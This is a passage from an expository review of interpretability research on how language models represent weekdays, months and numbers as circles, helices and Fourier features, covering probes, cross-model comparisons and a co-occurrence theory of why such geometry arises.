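Engels and colleagues describe these features as automatically discovered, which is only partly true. They found the circles by looking at plots of about 500 clusters, then checked how the same clusters scored. The ranking would have reduced the search from 1,000 clusters to a few dozen, but a person would still have had to recognise the circles. The ranking also depends on how one combines the two indices. When clusters were ranked on each index separately and given the better of the two ranks, the days came 8th and the years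 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

The rings usually lie in the second and third principal components, although a researcher would normally look at the first two. In these clusters, the first component measures how strongly the feature is present. The ring widens as the feature gets stronger, so in three dimensions the activations form something like a cone, with the weakest ones near the tip. They form a circle only when viewed along the cone's axis.

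In Mistral 7B, the team inspected about 2,000 of the clusters from layer 8 and found rings for days and months. These rings also included words that GPT-2's did not. The activations for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and those for "winter" between December and January. The weekday cluster persisted under moderate changes to the similarity threshold. A very low threshold merged all the entries into one cluster, while a very high one put each entry in its own cluster.

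The search found little else, and in Mistral it found no other clusters that were both interesting and clearly irreducible. The researchers say they don't know why. They may have failed to recognise some high-scoring features. Most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, or the clustering may have been too weak to isolate them. Language models may also have few such features. Because the search can't distinguish between these explanations, it doesn't show how common circles are among a model's features, only that a few familiar concepts form them.

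### Circles without an autoencoder

The evidence for circles in Llama 3 8B comes from a simpler method, because the team didn't run this search on that model. They also applied the simpler method to Mistral 7B. They wrote 49 weekday problems (7 starting days and 7 durations), such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and 144 month problems (12 starting months and 12 durations), such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They recorded the activation at the starting day or month in every prompt and applied PCA to these activations at each layer.

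Here the ring did appear in the first two components, at many but not all layers of both models. Two of the clearest examples were the weekdays in layer 30 of Mistral and the months in layer 5 of Llama. Some of the remaining variation came from the duration, which the prompt states before the day.

In Mistral, the two methods could be compared by projecting the layer 8 activations from the weekday problems onto the plane found with the SAE. The days formed a circle there too. This is stronger evidence than either plot alone, because the SAE was trained on general text, not on these 49 prompts.

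The components that contain the ring depend on what else varies between the prompts. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different clock hours. The first component followed the time of day and accounted for 19.5% of the variation. The weekday ring lay in the second and third, which accounted for 13.5% and 11.5%. A plot of the first two components would have missed the ring, as with the cones in GPT-2. Using the ring as a landmark therefore requires either a search rule that covers several planes or prompts in which little varies except the day.

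### Having the circle without the skill

Engels and colleagues also scored the models' answers to the calendar problems by comparing the day or month with the highest logit to the correct answer.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but it did no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic. Even a weak model may therefore have a circle that can serve as a landmark, but a researcher can't infer from the circle that the model is able to calculate with it. For Mistral and Llama, the team tested whether the models calculate with the circle by moving activations around it and observing the answers.

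Mistral and Llama made different kinds of mistakes. Of Mistral's 18 wrong answers about weekdays, 13 were one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong answers about months were one month too early. Llama answered "Tuesday" in 11 of its 20 weekday mistakes. Neither model could solve the same kind of problem in bare mathematical notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), so they seem to have needed the calendar wording.

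### Later findings in other models

Gupta and colleagues looked for the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the activations for each day over a set of sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and found the shortest closed route through the seven averages in the full activation space. The route followed calendar order in all three models. There are 360 possible orders, so this would rarely happen by chance, and the test doesn't require choosing a plane or judging a plot. GPT-2 XL passed the test even though it was the only version of GPT-2 without a clear position helix.

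The angles between days are better evidence than order alone that the arrangement is round, since points along a horseshoe could also be in the right order. In the weekday plane of Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, close to the 51.4 degrees between adjacent corners of a regular heptagon, measured from its centre.

The same study included nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. In Llama-3.1-8B, the day could be read almost perfectly at that name from the earliest layers on. At the tokens after it, accuracy was near chance in most layers, and the ring in layer 28 shrank to roughly a tenth of its size. The weekday's own token is therefore a better place to look for the ring than the end of the sentence.

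Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied a fourth model family in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month, and PCA of the activations at the month's name showed a circle. They also found a circle in simple word embeddings built from Wikipedia, where each word has one fixed vector, but they had to leave May out when fitting the components because "may" is also a common verb. Gemma can use the surrounding words to resolve this ambiguity, and when the prompt resolved it, the months became more circular from layer to layer. Years, which don't repeat, formed an open curve in both Gemma and the word embeddings, whereas Engels and colleagues reported a ring for twentieth-century years in GPT-2.

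| Model | Concept | Layer | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | days, months, years 1900s | 7 | SAE clusters | Engels and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | days, months | 8 | SAE clusters | Engels and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | days, months | many of 32 | PCA on calendar problems | Engels and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | days | 2 to 28 | shortest route through averages | Gupta and colleagues |
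| Mistral-7B-v0.1, GPT-2 XL | days | 2 | shortest route through averages | Gupta and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | months | clearer in later layers | PCA on a fixed prompt | Karkada and colleagues |

Feucht and colleagues also report circles for both days and months in Llama-3.1-8B. Together, these studies cover four model families from four developers, though for Gemma they report only months. All the models have open weights and at most 8 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2024. None of the studies examined a Qwen or DeepSeek model, or any of the much larger models behind today's commercial chatbots. The researchers found circles in every family they examined, but four families are limited evidence of what an unfamiliar model will contain.

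For languages other than English, the evidence is indirect. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models trained on different mixtures of five languages. When they continued the sequence "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday", their middle layers relied on groups of features shared by all five languages, while their early and late layers were more language-specific. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares calendar geometry with accuracy on date problems in languages including English, Chinese and Hausa, but it measures how closely time follows a straight line. Neither study tested for a circle, so it remains open whether Chinese or Hausa day names form one, and whether it would lie in the same plane as the English one.

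## How similar are the periodic number representations of different models?

Numbers allow a closer comparison between models than weekdays do, because there are only seven weekdays, while many models have a separate token for every whole number up to several hundred. Researchers have also examined numbers in more models, including some much larger ones. The periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in almost all the models examined, but models with the same periods can differ in whether a probe can read a number's last digit.

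### Fourier features in addition

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model then got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They converted the output of each attention and MLP block into scores for the possible answers, and broke these scores down into waves. Among the fast waves, the strongest had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. These periods all divide evenly into 10, so the waves repeat every 10 numbers, as the last digit does.

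For 15 + 93, the wave with period 2 peaks at even numbers, and the one with period 10 peaks at 98, 108 and 118. Slow waves are highest near numbers of roughly the right size. The sum of the waves peaks at 108.

The researchers tested this account by filtering out some of the waves. Removing the slow waves from the MLP outputs reduced accuracy to 35.89%, and the wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention outputs reduced it to 78.36%, and the errors were all smaller than 6. Removing the fast waves from the MLP outputs or the slow waves from the attention outputs made little difference, so the MLPs mainly supplied the size of the answer and attention mainly supplied the last digit.

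The periodic structure came from pre-training on ordinary text. GPT-2 XL trained only on addition, starting from random weights, did not develop this structure and reached only 94.44% accuracy. GPT-2 small reached 53.95% under the same conditions, but it reached 100% in all five runs when its number embeddings were copied from the pre-trained model and held fixed, even though every other weight started at random. The embeddings of other pre-trained models had similar periods.

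GPT-J and Phi-2 also had these waves when prompted with four worked examples instead of being fine-tuned. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but all their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. That fits the Fourier account, though forgetting a carry in column addition would cause the same kind of error.

Levy and Geva reached a related conclusion in a 2024 paper on digit representations in base 10. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Levy and Geva modelled numbers as a circle in base 10 but had limited evidence that models use this representation.

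### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied what shape the periods form together in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively. After GPT-J's first layer, the representations of the numbers had the familiar periods, and their first principal component rose in nearly a straight line from 0 to 99. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so with a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 sit one above another on successive turns.

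The full model has four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a single line:

activation for n ≈ C × [n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), …, cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100)]

The researchers fitted the matrix C to each model by regression. Nine values describe each number, but one of them, the sine for T = 2, is zero for every whole number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgement in choosing the periods. They included 100 partly because people count in base 10. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, possibly because no wave in the analysis has a period of exactly 2 when the count is odd. They acknowledge this weakness and rely more on causal tests.

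In these tests, they ran GPT-J on one sum, then inserted an approximation of its activation for the first number into a run with a different first number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the original sum's answer. At the best layer, the average gains were:

| What they inserted | Gain in logit |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
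| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect and did better than nine principal components. It also beat PCA on numbers left out of the fit. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any arrangement.

Pythia and Llama gave similar results for the input numbers. But the helix doesn't fully describe how a model represents a number. In GPT-J, principal components worked better on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5. The first principal component also jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. Each model also has its own C, so the shared formula doesn't show how closely their number representations match.

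### Comparing number embeddings across model families

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) used representational similarity analysis to compare the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. This method makes a table for each model of how similar every pair of numbers is, then compares the tables. If 7 is closer to 17 than to 12 in two models, that counts towards agreement between them. Comparing the embeddings coordinate by coordinate would be meaningless because each model has its own axes, and often a different number of them, whereas rotating all of a model's vectors together doesn't change its table.

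The baseline was the same analysis repeated with 1,000 random word pieces found in every model's vocabulary. For every pair of models, the numbers matched better than the word pieces did. The Phi models matched the others less closely.

Next, the researchers ranked the frequencies in each model's number embeddings by strength. The same 63 frequencies ranked highest in every model, but the models showed no such agreement for random word pieces. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest cut-off with perfect agreement, which makes the figure less impressive. At cut-offs above about 250, the models agreed more on the word pieces than on the numbers. The comparison also ignores the order of the frequencies within the top 63.

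### One kind of probe, many trained probes

To find out whether the waves identify individual numbers, Štefánik and colleagues built a probe out of sine waves. Given an activation x, it scores every number r from 0 to 999:

score(r) = Σⱼ aⱼ sin(φⱼ + fⱼr) × (Wx)ⱼ

Here W is a matrix that turns the activation into one weight for each wave. The probe also learns each wave's amplitude a, phase φ and frequency f. Its answer is the number with the highest score. An earlier probe by Kadlčík and colleagues encouraged a wave-like solution, but this one requires it.

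The researchers trained and tested both probes on activations from natural text, such as recipes, medical codes and legal documents, and kept the test numbers out of training. In six models, the probes nearly always identified more than 80% of the numbers, and usually more than 90%. Guessing would be right once in a thousand. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural text also worked on artificial sums, but those trained on artificial sums did much worse on natural text.

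A probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B worked on most other layers, again except the first and last. In all six models, probes trained on every layer but one were close to 100% accurate on the missing layer, as long as it was a middle layer. The residual stream that runs through all the layers helps explain this.

The probe also worked on calendar words. The researchers left out one word at a time, trained the probe on the rest, and tested whether it could place the missing word. In every model, it correctly placed six of the seven days and eleven of the twelve months. The errors were always on the first item, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December, so they came from how the probe handles the value zero. These results don't prove that the days form a closed ring, because the frequencies are free to vary and part of a slow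 wave could also fit an open arc.

The same kind of probe worked on every model tested, but it was trained separately for each one, so these results don't show that a single trained probe works on every model. The transfer tests moved trained probes only between layers of the same model. Moving one to another model would often be impossible without changes, since a matrix W trained on Llama 3 8B takes 4,096 values as input and GPT-2 small's activations have only 768. Even where the sizes match, W would project onto the wrong directions. The same list of frequencies might work for another model, but W would still have to be retrained or converted.

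### Spikes without readable remainders

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same periods in a much wider range of models than these earlier studies examined. They calculated how strongly each frequency appears in a model's number embeddings, and call a frequency that stands out from its neighbours a spike. Transformers ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. So did models with other architectures, such as Mamba and xLSTM, and two older sets of word vectors, GloVe and FastText.

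Fu and colleagues found spikes at the same periods without using a model, when they replaced each number's embedding with a single value, how often the number appears in the training text. Writers presumably use round numbers more often, so the counts rise and fall with the last digit. Spikes in a model's embeddings could therefore reflect only how common each number is. The agreement on 63 frequencies could have the same explanation, though the accuracy of the sine-wave probes shows that those models had learned much more than how common each number is.

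To check what the spikes mean, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to give a number's remainder when divided by T. With T = 10, this is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0% means chance accuracy, and 100% means perfect accuracy. At T = 10, a κ of 85% means the probe is right about 86.5% of the time.

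They then trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, using the Llama 3 tokeniser. Most had about 300 million parameters. One was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Another was Gated DeltaNet, a newer design of the same general type.

| Source of the embeddings | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10? | κ at T = 2 | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
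| Transformer | yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | yes | chance | chance |
| Number frequencies alone | yes | chance | chance |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer did, but a linear probe could not recover the last digit from it at all. Fu and colleagues use "spectral convergence" for agreement on the spikes and "geometric convergence" for the appearance of linearly separable remainders. All four sources in the table show spectral convergence, but only two also show geometric convergence.

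### Why a strong wave can be unreadable

A two-part theorem by Fu and colleagues explains how the two can differ. Let Φ_T be the total power at periods T, T/2, T/3 and so on, whose components all repeat every T.

First, if Φ_T is zero, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, and a linear probe trained by logistic regression, as theirs were, can't do better than chance. A hand-made rule sometimes can. Suppose the numbers 0 to 3 have embeddings −1, 0, 1 and 0. The even and odd embeddings both average 0, but a rule that calls a number even if its embedding is above 0.5, and odd otherwise, is right for three of the four numbers.

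The first part also suggests why the transformer's κ was 85.4 at T = 10 but only 63.5 at T = 5, even though a number's last digit determines its remainder after dividing by 5. On a circle with period 10, any two digits with the same remainder modulo 5, such as 2 and 7, lie opposite each other, so their average is the centre. A linear probe for T = 5 therefore needs a separate wave with period 5, however clear the period-10 circle is.

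Second, Φ_T can be as large as one likes while the best linear classifier stays arbitrarily close to chance. To prove this, Fu and colleagues built one-dimensional embeddings. They wrote each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T below n, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm

A spreads the remainders apart, and B spreads the blocks apart. For the numbers 0 to 24, with T = 5, A = 1 and B = 0.01, the numbers 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 sit at 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Those with remainder 1 sit from 1 to 1.04, and so on. Cuts at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 separate all five remainders.

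If B = 10, the first block sits at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and so on. The remainders now repeat along the line in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most five intervals, one for each remainder, so it gets most numbers wrong.

| | B = 0.01 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Φ₅ | 50 | 50 |
| Variance between remainders | 2 | 2 |
| Variance within a remainder | 0.0002 | 200 |
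| Best possible accuracy | 100% | 36% |

Φ₅ depends only on A. The general limit on accuracy for N numbers is 1/T + (T − 1)/N. With T = 10 and N = 1,000, the limit is 10.9%, barely above chance.

However, total power doesn't guarantee a visible spike. With B = 10, the frequencies on either side of 1/5 have more power than 1/5 itself, so a plot of this small example would show no spike there. The LSTM is more convincing because its spikes are visible.

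In real embeddings, which have many dimensions, a probe looks for the direction with the highest ratio of variance between remainders to variance within them. Fu and colleagues prove that this best ratio lies between two limits:

Φ_T / (N(T − 1)λ_max) ≤ best ratio ≤ Φ_T / (Nλ_min)

Here λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest variances, along any direction, among numbers with the same remainder. In the LSTM, λ_max was 8,569 times λ_min. At T = 10 this puts the two limits about 77,000 times apart, so the power is almost no help in predicting how well a probe will do. The LSTM's best ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Its periodic signal lay along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also varied widely.

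### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues next altered what the transformer could learn from the text. In some runs they split the text into segments, limited how many number tokens each segment could contain, and prevented the model from looking from one segment to another. In others they shortened the context, the stretch of text the model can see at once. They also replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from other documents, or redrew each number at random while keeping the overall frequencies the same.

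| Training condition | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in a segment | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers in a segment | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| At most 1 number in a segment | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn at random | chance |

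The spikes were almost identical under every condition, including the last, where only the frequencies of the numbers remained. Those frequencies alone were not enough to make last digits readable. A model that never saw two numbers together still reached 45.0, so the words around a number carry some of the information about its last digit. The rest came from other numbers nearby and from longer stretches of text. Karkada and colleagues give a theory of how these co-occurrence patterns produce circles.

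The spikes and the readable remainders both grew gradually during training, not suddenly as in grokking. Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the finished models on addition with 6- and 9-digit numbers. The model trained on unaltered text learned faster than the one trained on random numbers. The difference can't be credited to readable remainders alone, because the second model had also missed everything else that text could teach it about numbers.

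### Architecture and optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. Fu and colleagues compared two optimisers, AdamW and the newer Muon, on three architectures. The table gives κ at T = 10.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Neither optimiser was always better, and the spikes were nearly the same throughout. The LSTM was trained with AdamW, so it is fairest to compare it with the transformer's 72.1, which is still far above chance.

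Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. But adding residual connections, which give a network a residual stream like a transformer's, raised κ from chance to 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10. The ratio of λ_max to λ_min fell from 8,569 to 1,048. The earlier failure was therefore not a limit of recurrent networks in general.

The results for published models are more uniform than those for the small experimental ones. Fu and colleagues tested eight, and these are the κ values for five of them:

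| Model | Parameters | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

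Remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfectly readable in all eight models. The models differed widely on remainders modulo 3 and 7, and some of the larger ones had structure that the smaller ones lacked. It is therefore much safer to expect a period of 10 than a period of 7 in an unfamiliar model.

### The tokeniser's part

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, and the results depended on how the tokeniser split numbers. Llama 3's tokeniser splits a nine-digit number into three tokens of three digits each, so the model has to produce each group of three digits in the sum separately. If the last groups are 789 and 456, their sum is 1,245, so the model must write 245 and carry 1. Producing the last group is therefore addition modulo 1,000, and a number's remainder modulo 1,000 also determines its remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. These models had sharp spikes and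 nearly perfect κ at all three, with both optimisers.

When every number and sum was below 1,000, each fitted into one token and no sum wrapped round. The models' spikes then varied with the optimiser and random seed, and κ stayed near chance. A circular probe for the last digit was 84% accurate on a model trained with nine-digit numbers, but only 11% accurate on one trained with three-digit numbers. Changing only the tokeniser had a similar effect. Models trained on six-digit addition learned the usual periods when the tokeniser split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it kept most numbers whole.

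The number base also mattered. Probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 from models trained on addition in base 15. In base 16, the probes failed and the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues argue that addition in base 10 or 15 splits into two smaller independent tasks because each base is the product of two numbers with no common factor, whereas 16 is not. This explanation seems incomplete, because in base 16, as in any other even base, whether a sum is even or odd still depends only on whether the two inputs are even or odd.

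These tests varied the tokeniser only for models trained on addition. In pre-trained models, the tokeniser at least determines whether a number has a single embedding to compare. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma 2 9B gives each digit its own token. It therefore has no single embedding for 37, and a researcher would have to look for the circle in later activations. This can work in principle, because Fu and colleagues could read the last digit of numbers almost perfectly from the middle layers of other models, which split the numbers of up to six digits into two or three tokens.

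### What "the same representation" can mean

Two models can have the same spectrum, meaning the same periods stand out in their number embeddings. This is the most widespread similarity but the weakest, because the same periods also stand out in a table of number frequencies.

Two models can also have the same separability, meaning a linear probe can read the same remainders from both. For remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, the evidence covers eight published models of very different sizes and designs. But separability doesn't require a circle. The successor heads that Gould and colleagues studied receive vectors with a separate direction for each of the ten last digits. If those directions are at right angles, every digit is equally far from every other, whereas on a circle 7 is close to 8 and far from 2. A linear probe would score 100% on either arrangement, and both would have Fourier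 power at period 10. "Geometric convergence", as Fu and colleagues define it, is therefore weaker evidence of a shared shape than the name suggests.

A stricter standard is that two models' number embeddings have the same geometry up to rotation, so that rotating one model's embeddings would place each number on its counterpart in the other. The closest evidence for this is the similarity tables of Štefánik and colleagues, which show that numbers match better than other word pieces do, but not that the match is exact. A more direct test would fit a rotation on some of the numbers and check whether it maps the rest onto their counterparts.

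Finally, two models can use the representation in the same way. Evidence on this is the most limited, and some of it points to differences. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for the answer to a sum had less effect on the output in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, although all three had helices for the inputs. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama to 28 neurons that the model also uses for months, weekdays and hours.

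The standard a landmark must meet depends on how it will be used. A researcher testing whether a linear probe works on a new model needs only separability, and the last digit is a good candidate because it was readable in every published model tested. Transferring a trained probe or steering vector from one model to another requires matching geometry, for which the evidence is much weaker.

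## Why do separately trained models form the same circles?

Different developers trained GPT-2, Mistral, Llama and Gemma, but all four models learned from large amounts of English text, in which "January" appears near "February" more often than near "July". Karkada and colleagues proved that such regularities are enough to place the months on a circle in simple word embeddings. They argue that language models form circles for the same reason.

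### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts from how often two words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words in the text consists of i and j, and let Pᵢ be the overall frequency of word i. If the two words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Their association is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Association runs from −2 to 2. Unrelated words score 0, and words that appear together three times as often as they would by chance score 1.

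The theory builds on an earlier result about word2vec, a widely used method of the 2010s for learning word embeddings. Training with word2vec approximately finds vectors w whose dot products equal these associations:

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ

Embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they can't match the whole table of associations. The closest approximation keeps only the table's strongest patterns, which are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Each of these eigenvectors supplies one coordinate of every word's embedding, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

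### Why equal intervals produce a circle

Suppose the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, counted the shorter way around the year. January and February are then as closely associated as November and December, or December and January. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. It makes the table of associations between months circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

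As an example, let the association be 1 for a month with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 at a distance of two months, 0.1 at three, and zero beyond that. The row for January is:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Now give each month the value cos θ, where θ starts at 0 degrees in January and grows by 30 degrees a month. Multiplying a month's row by this wave adds up the values of the months around it, weighted by association. Those months come in pairs, one an angle φ ahead and one the same angle behind, and

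cos(θ + φ) + cos(θ − φ) = 2 cos φ × cos θ

Each pair therefore contributes a fixed multiple of the month's own value, and the multiple is the same for every month. This makes the wave an eigenvector. The same identity holds for sin θ, so the sine wave is an eigenvector too, with the same eigenvalue. For waves that go round k times a year, the eigenvalue is

λₖ = 1 + 2(0.6 cos 30k° + 0.3 cos 60k° + 0.1 cos 90k°)

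With k = 1 this is 1 + 2(0.52 + 0.15 + 0) = 2.34. The full set is:

| Turns per year (k) | Eigenvalue | Number of directions | Share of variation without the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2.34 | 2 | 52% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 2 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1 | 2% |

The largest eigenvalue belongs to the constant direction, which adds the same number to every month. PCA removes this direction by subtracting the mean. The largest remaining eigenvalues belong to the pair of waves that complete one cycle per year, so the first two principal components place each month at a fixed multiple of (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the month's angle around the year. The months therefore form a circle in calendar order.

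The twice-around pair is too large to ignore. It raises and lowers the months twice per turn, which bends the circle into a saddle in three dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found this shape in real month vectors and named it after Pringles crisps.

The circle depends on the association falling off with distance. If every pair of different months had an association of 0.3, every wave would have the same eigenvalue, 0.7, and no plane would stand out. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) gives a derivation for another part of a language model, the matrix that turns the last activation into logits. It predicts a circulant pattern for weekdays and vectors that are all equally far apart for interchangeable items such as forks, plates and cups.

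The sine and cosine share an eigenvalue, so the theory determines the circle's plane and size, but not where January lies on it or which way the months run. Two models trained on text with the same statistics should therefore have month circles with the same shape but unrelated orientations.

### Does real text have this symmetry?

Karkada and colleagues took the 25,000 most common words in about 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair appeared within 16 words of each other. Associations between months depended mostly on the interval between them and fell roughly exponentially as it grew. The main exception was the diagonal, each month's association with itself. This doesn't affect the circle, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry adds that amount to every eigenvalue. In the example, raising the self-association from 1 to 2 would raise the eigenvalues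 2.34 and 1.10 to 3.34 and 2.10, and the once-around pair would still come first.

Embeddings built from these counts formed the predicted circle. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates followed the predicted curves, including the faster waves. According to the theory, years form an open curve because they have a first and a last member. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years that their associations with other years depend on more than the time between them.

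The checks on larger models are narrower. The researchers examined months, years and US states in Gemma 2 2B, but only the 48 contiguous states in EmbeddingGemma, a text-embedding model that turns a whole passage into one vector. There the leading components varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts for places whose association depends on distance. The match for states is qualitative, and the researchers did not test weekdays.

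The basic theory also assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive. A modified version of the theory allows negative eigenvalues. Even then, the researchers could predict the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their overall size.

### Why the circle survives without the month pairs

If the circle came only from months appearing near one another, removing those pairs should destroy it. To test this, the researchers set all 144 month-by-month associations in the table to zero and built 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the result. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the original associations. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the researchers edited the table, not the text.

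The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". December and January have similar associations with many such words, so their vectors have to be similar, even when the table has a zero for the pair itself.

Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, a quantity that influences the text without appearing in it as a word. Here it is the time of year, t. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its frequency varies as

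P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at the peak and falls away on both sides. Averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. If the peaks are spread evenly through the year, the whole family of seasonal words, months included, has a circulant table. Its eigenvalues grow with the size of the family, but the number of deleted entries stays at 144.

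In the worked example, if 99 other words share each month's place in the year, all the eigenvalues become 100 times as large, so the once-around pair rises from 2.34 to 234. Deleting the month-by-month block can change an eigenvalue by at most 3, the block's largest eigenvalue. If the table contained only the twelve months, the same deletion would remove every entry.

The limited size of the embeddings also matters. In the basic theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce the zeros. Smaller vectors keep only the strongest patterns, including season.

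Further tests support this explanation. The months again formed a circle in a small table of the months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month pairs still at zero. When the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. Adding more words improved the reconstruction, and seasonal words improved it faster than random ones.

All these deletions involved word embeddings. The researchers did not train a language model on altered month statistics. The closest evidence from language models comes from experiments in which Fu and colleagues redrew the numbers in the training text.

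### Circles as a form of compression

A related explanation starts from lack of space. A network that has to represent more words than it has dimensions can't give each word a direction at right angles to all the others. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied what it does instead. They cut a collection of Wikipedia articles into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each record x into m numbers and rebuild it:

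rebuilt record = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the vector for one word. With m = 1,000, the columns for the months formed a circle. The original records also formed a circle when the researchers applied PCA to the entries for the twelve months, which shows that the pattern was already in the data.

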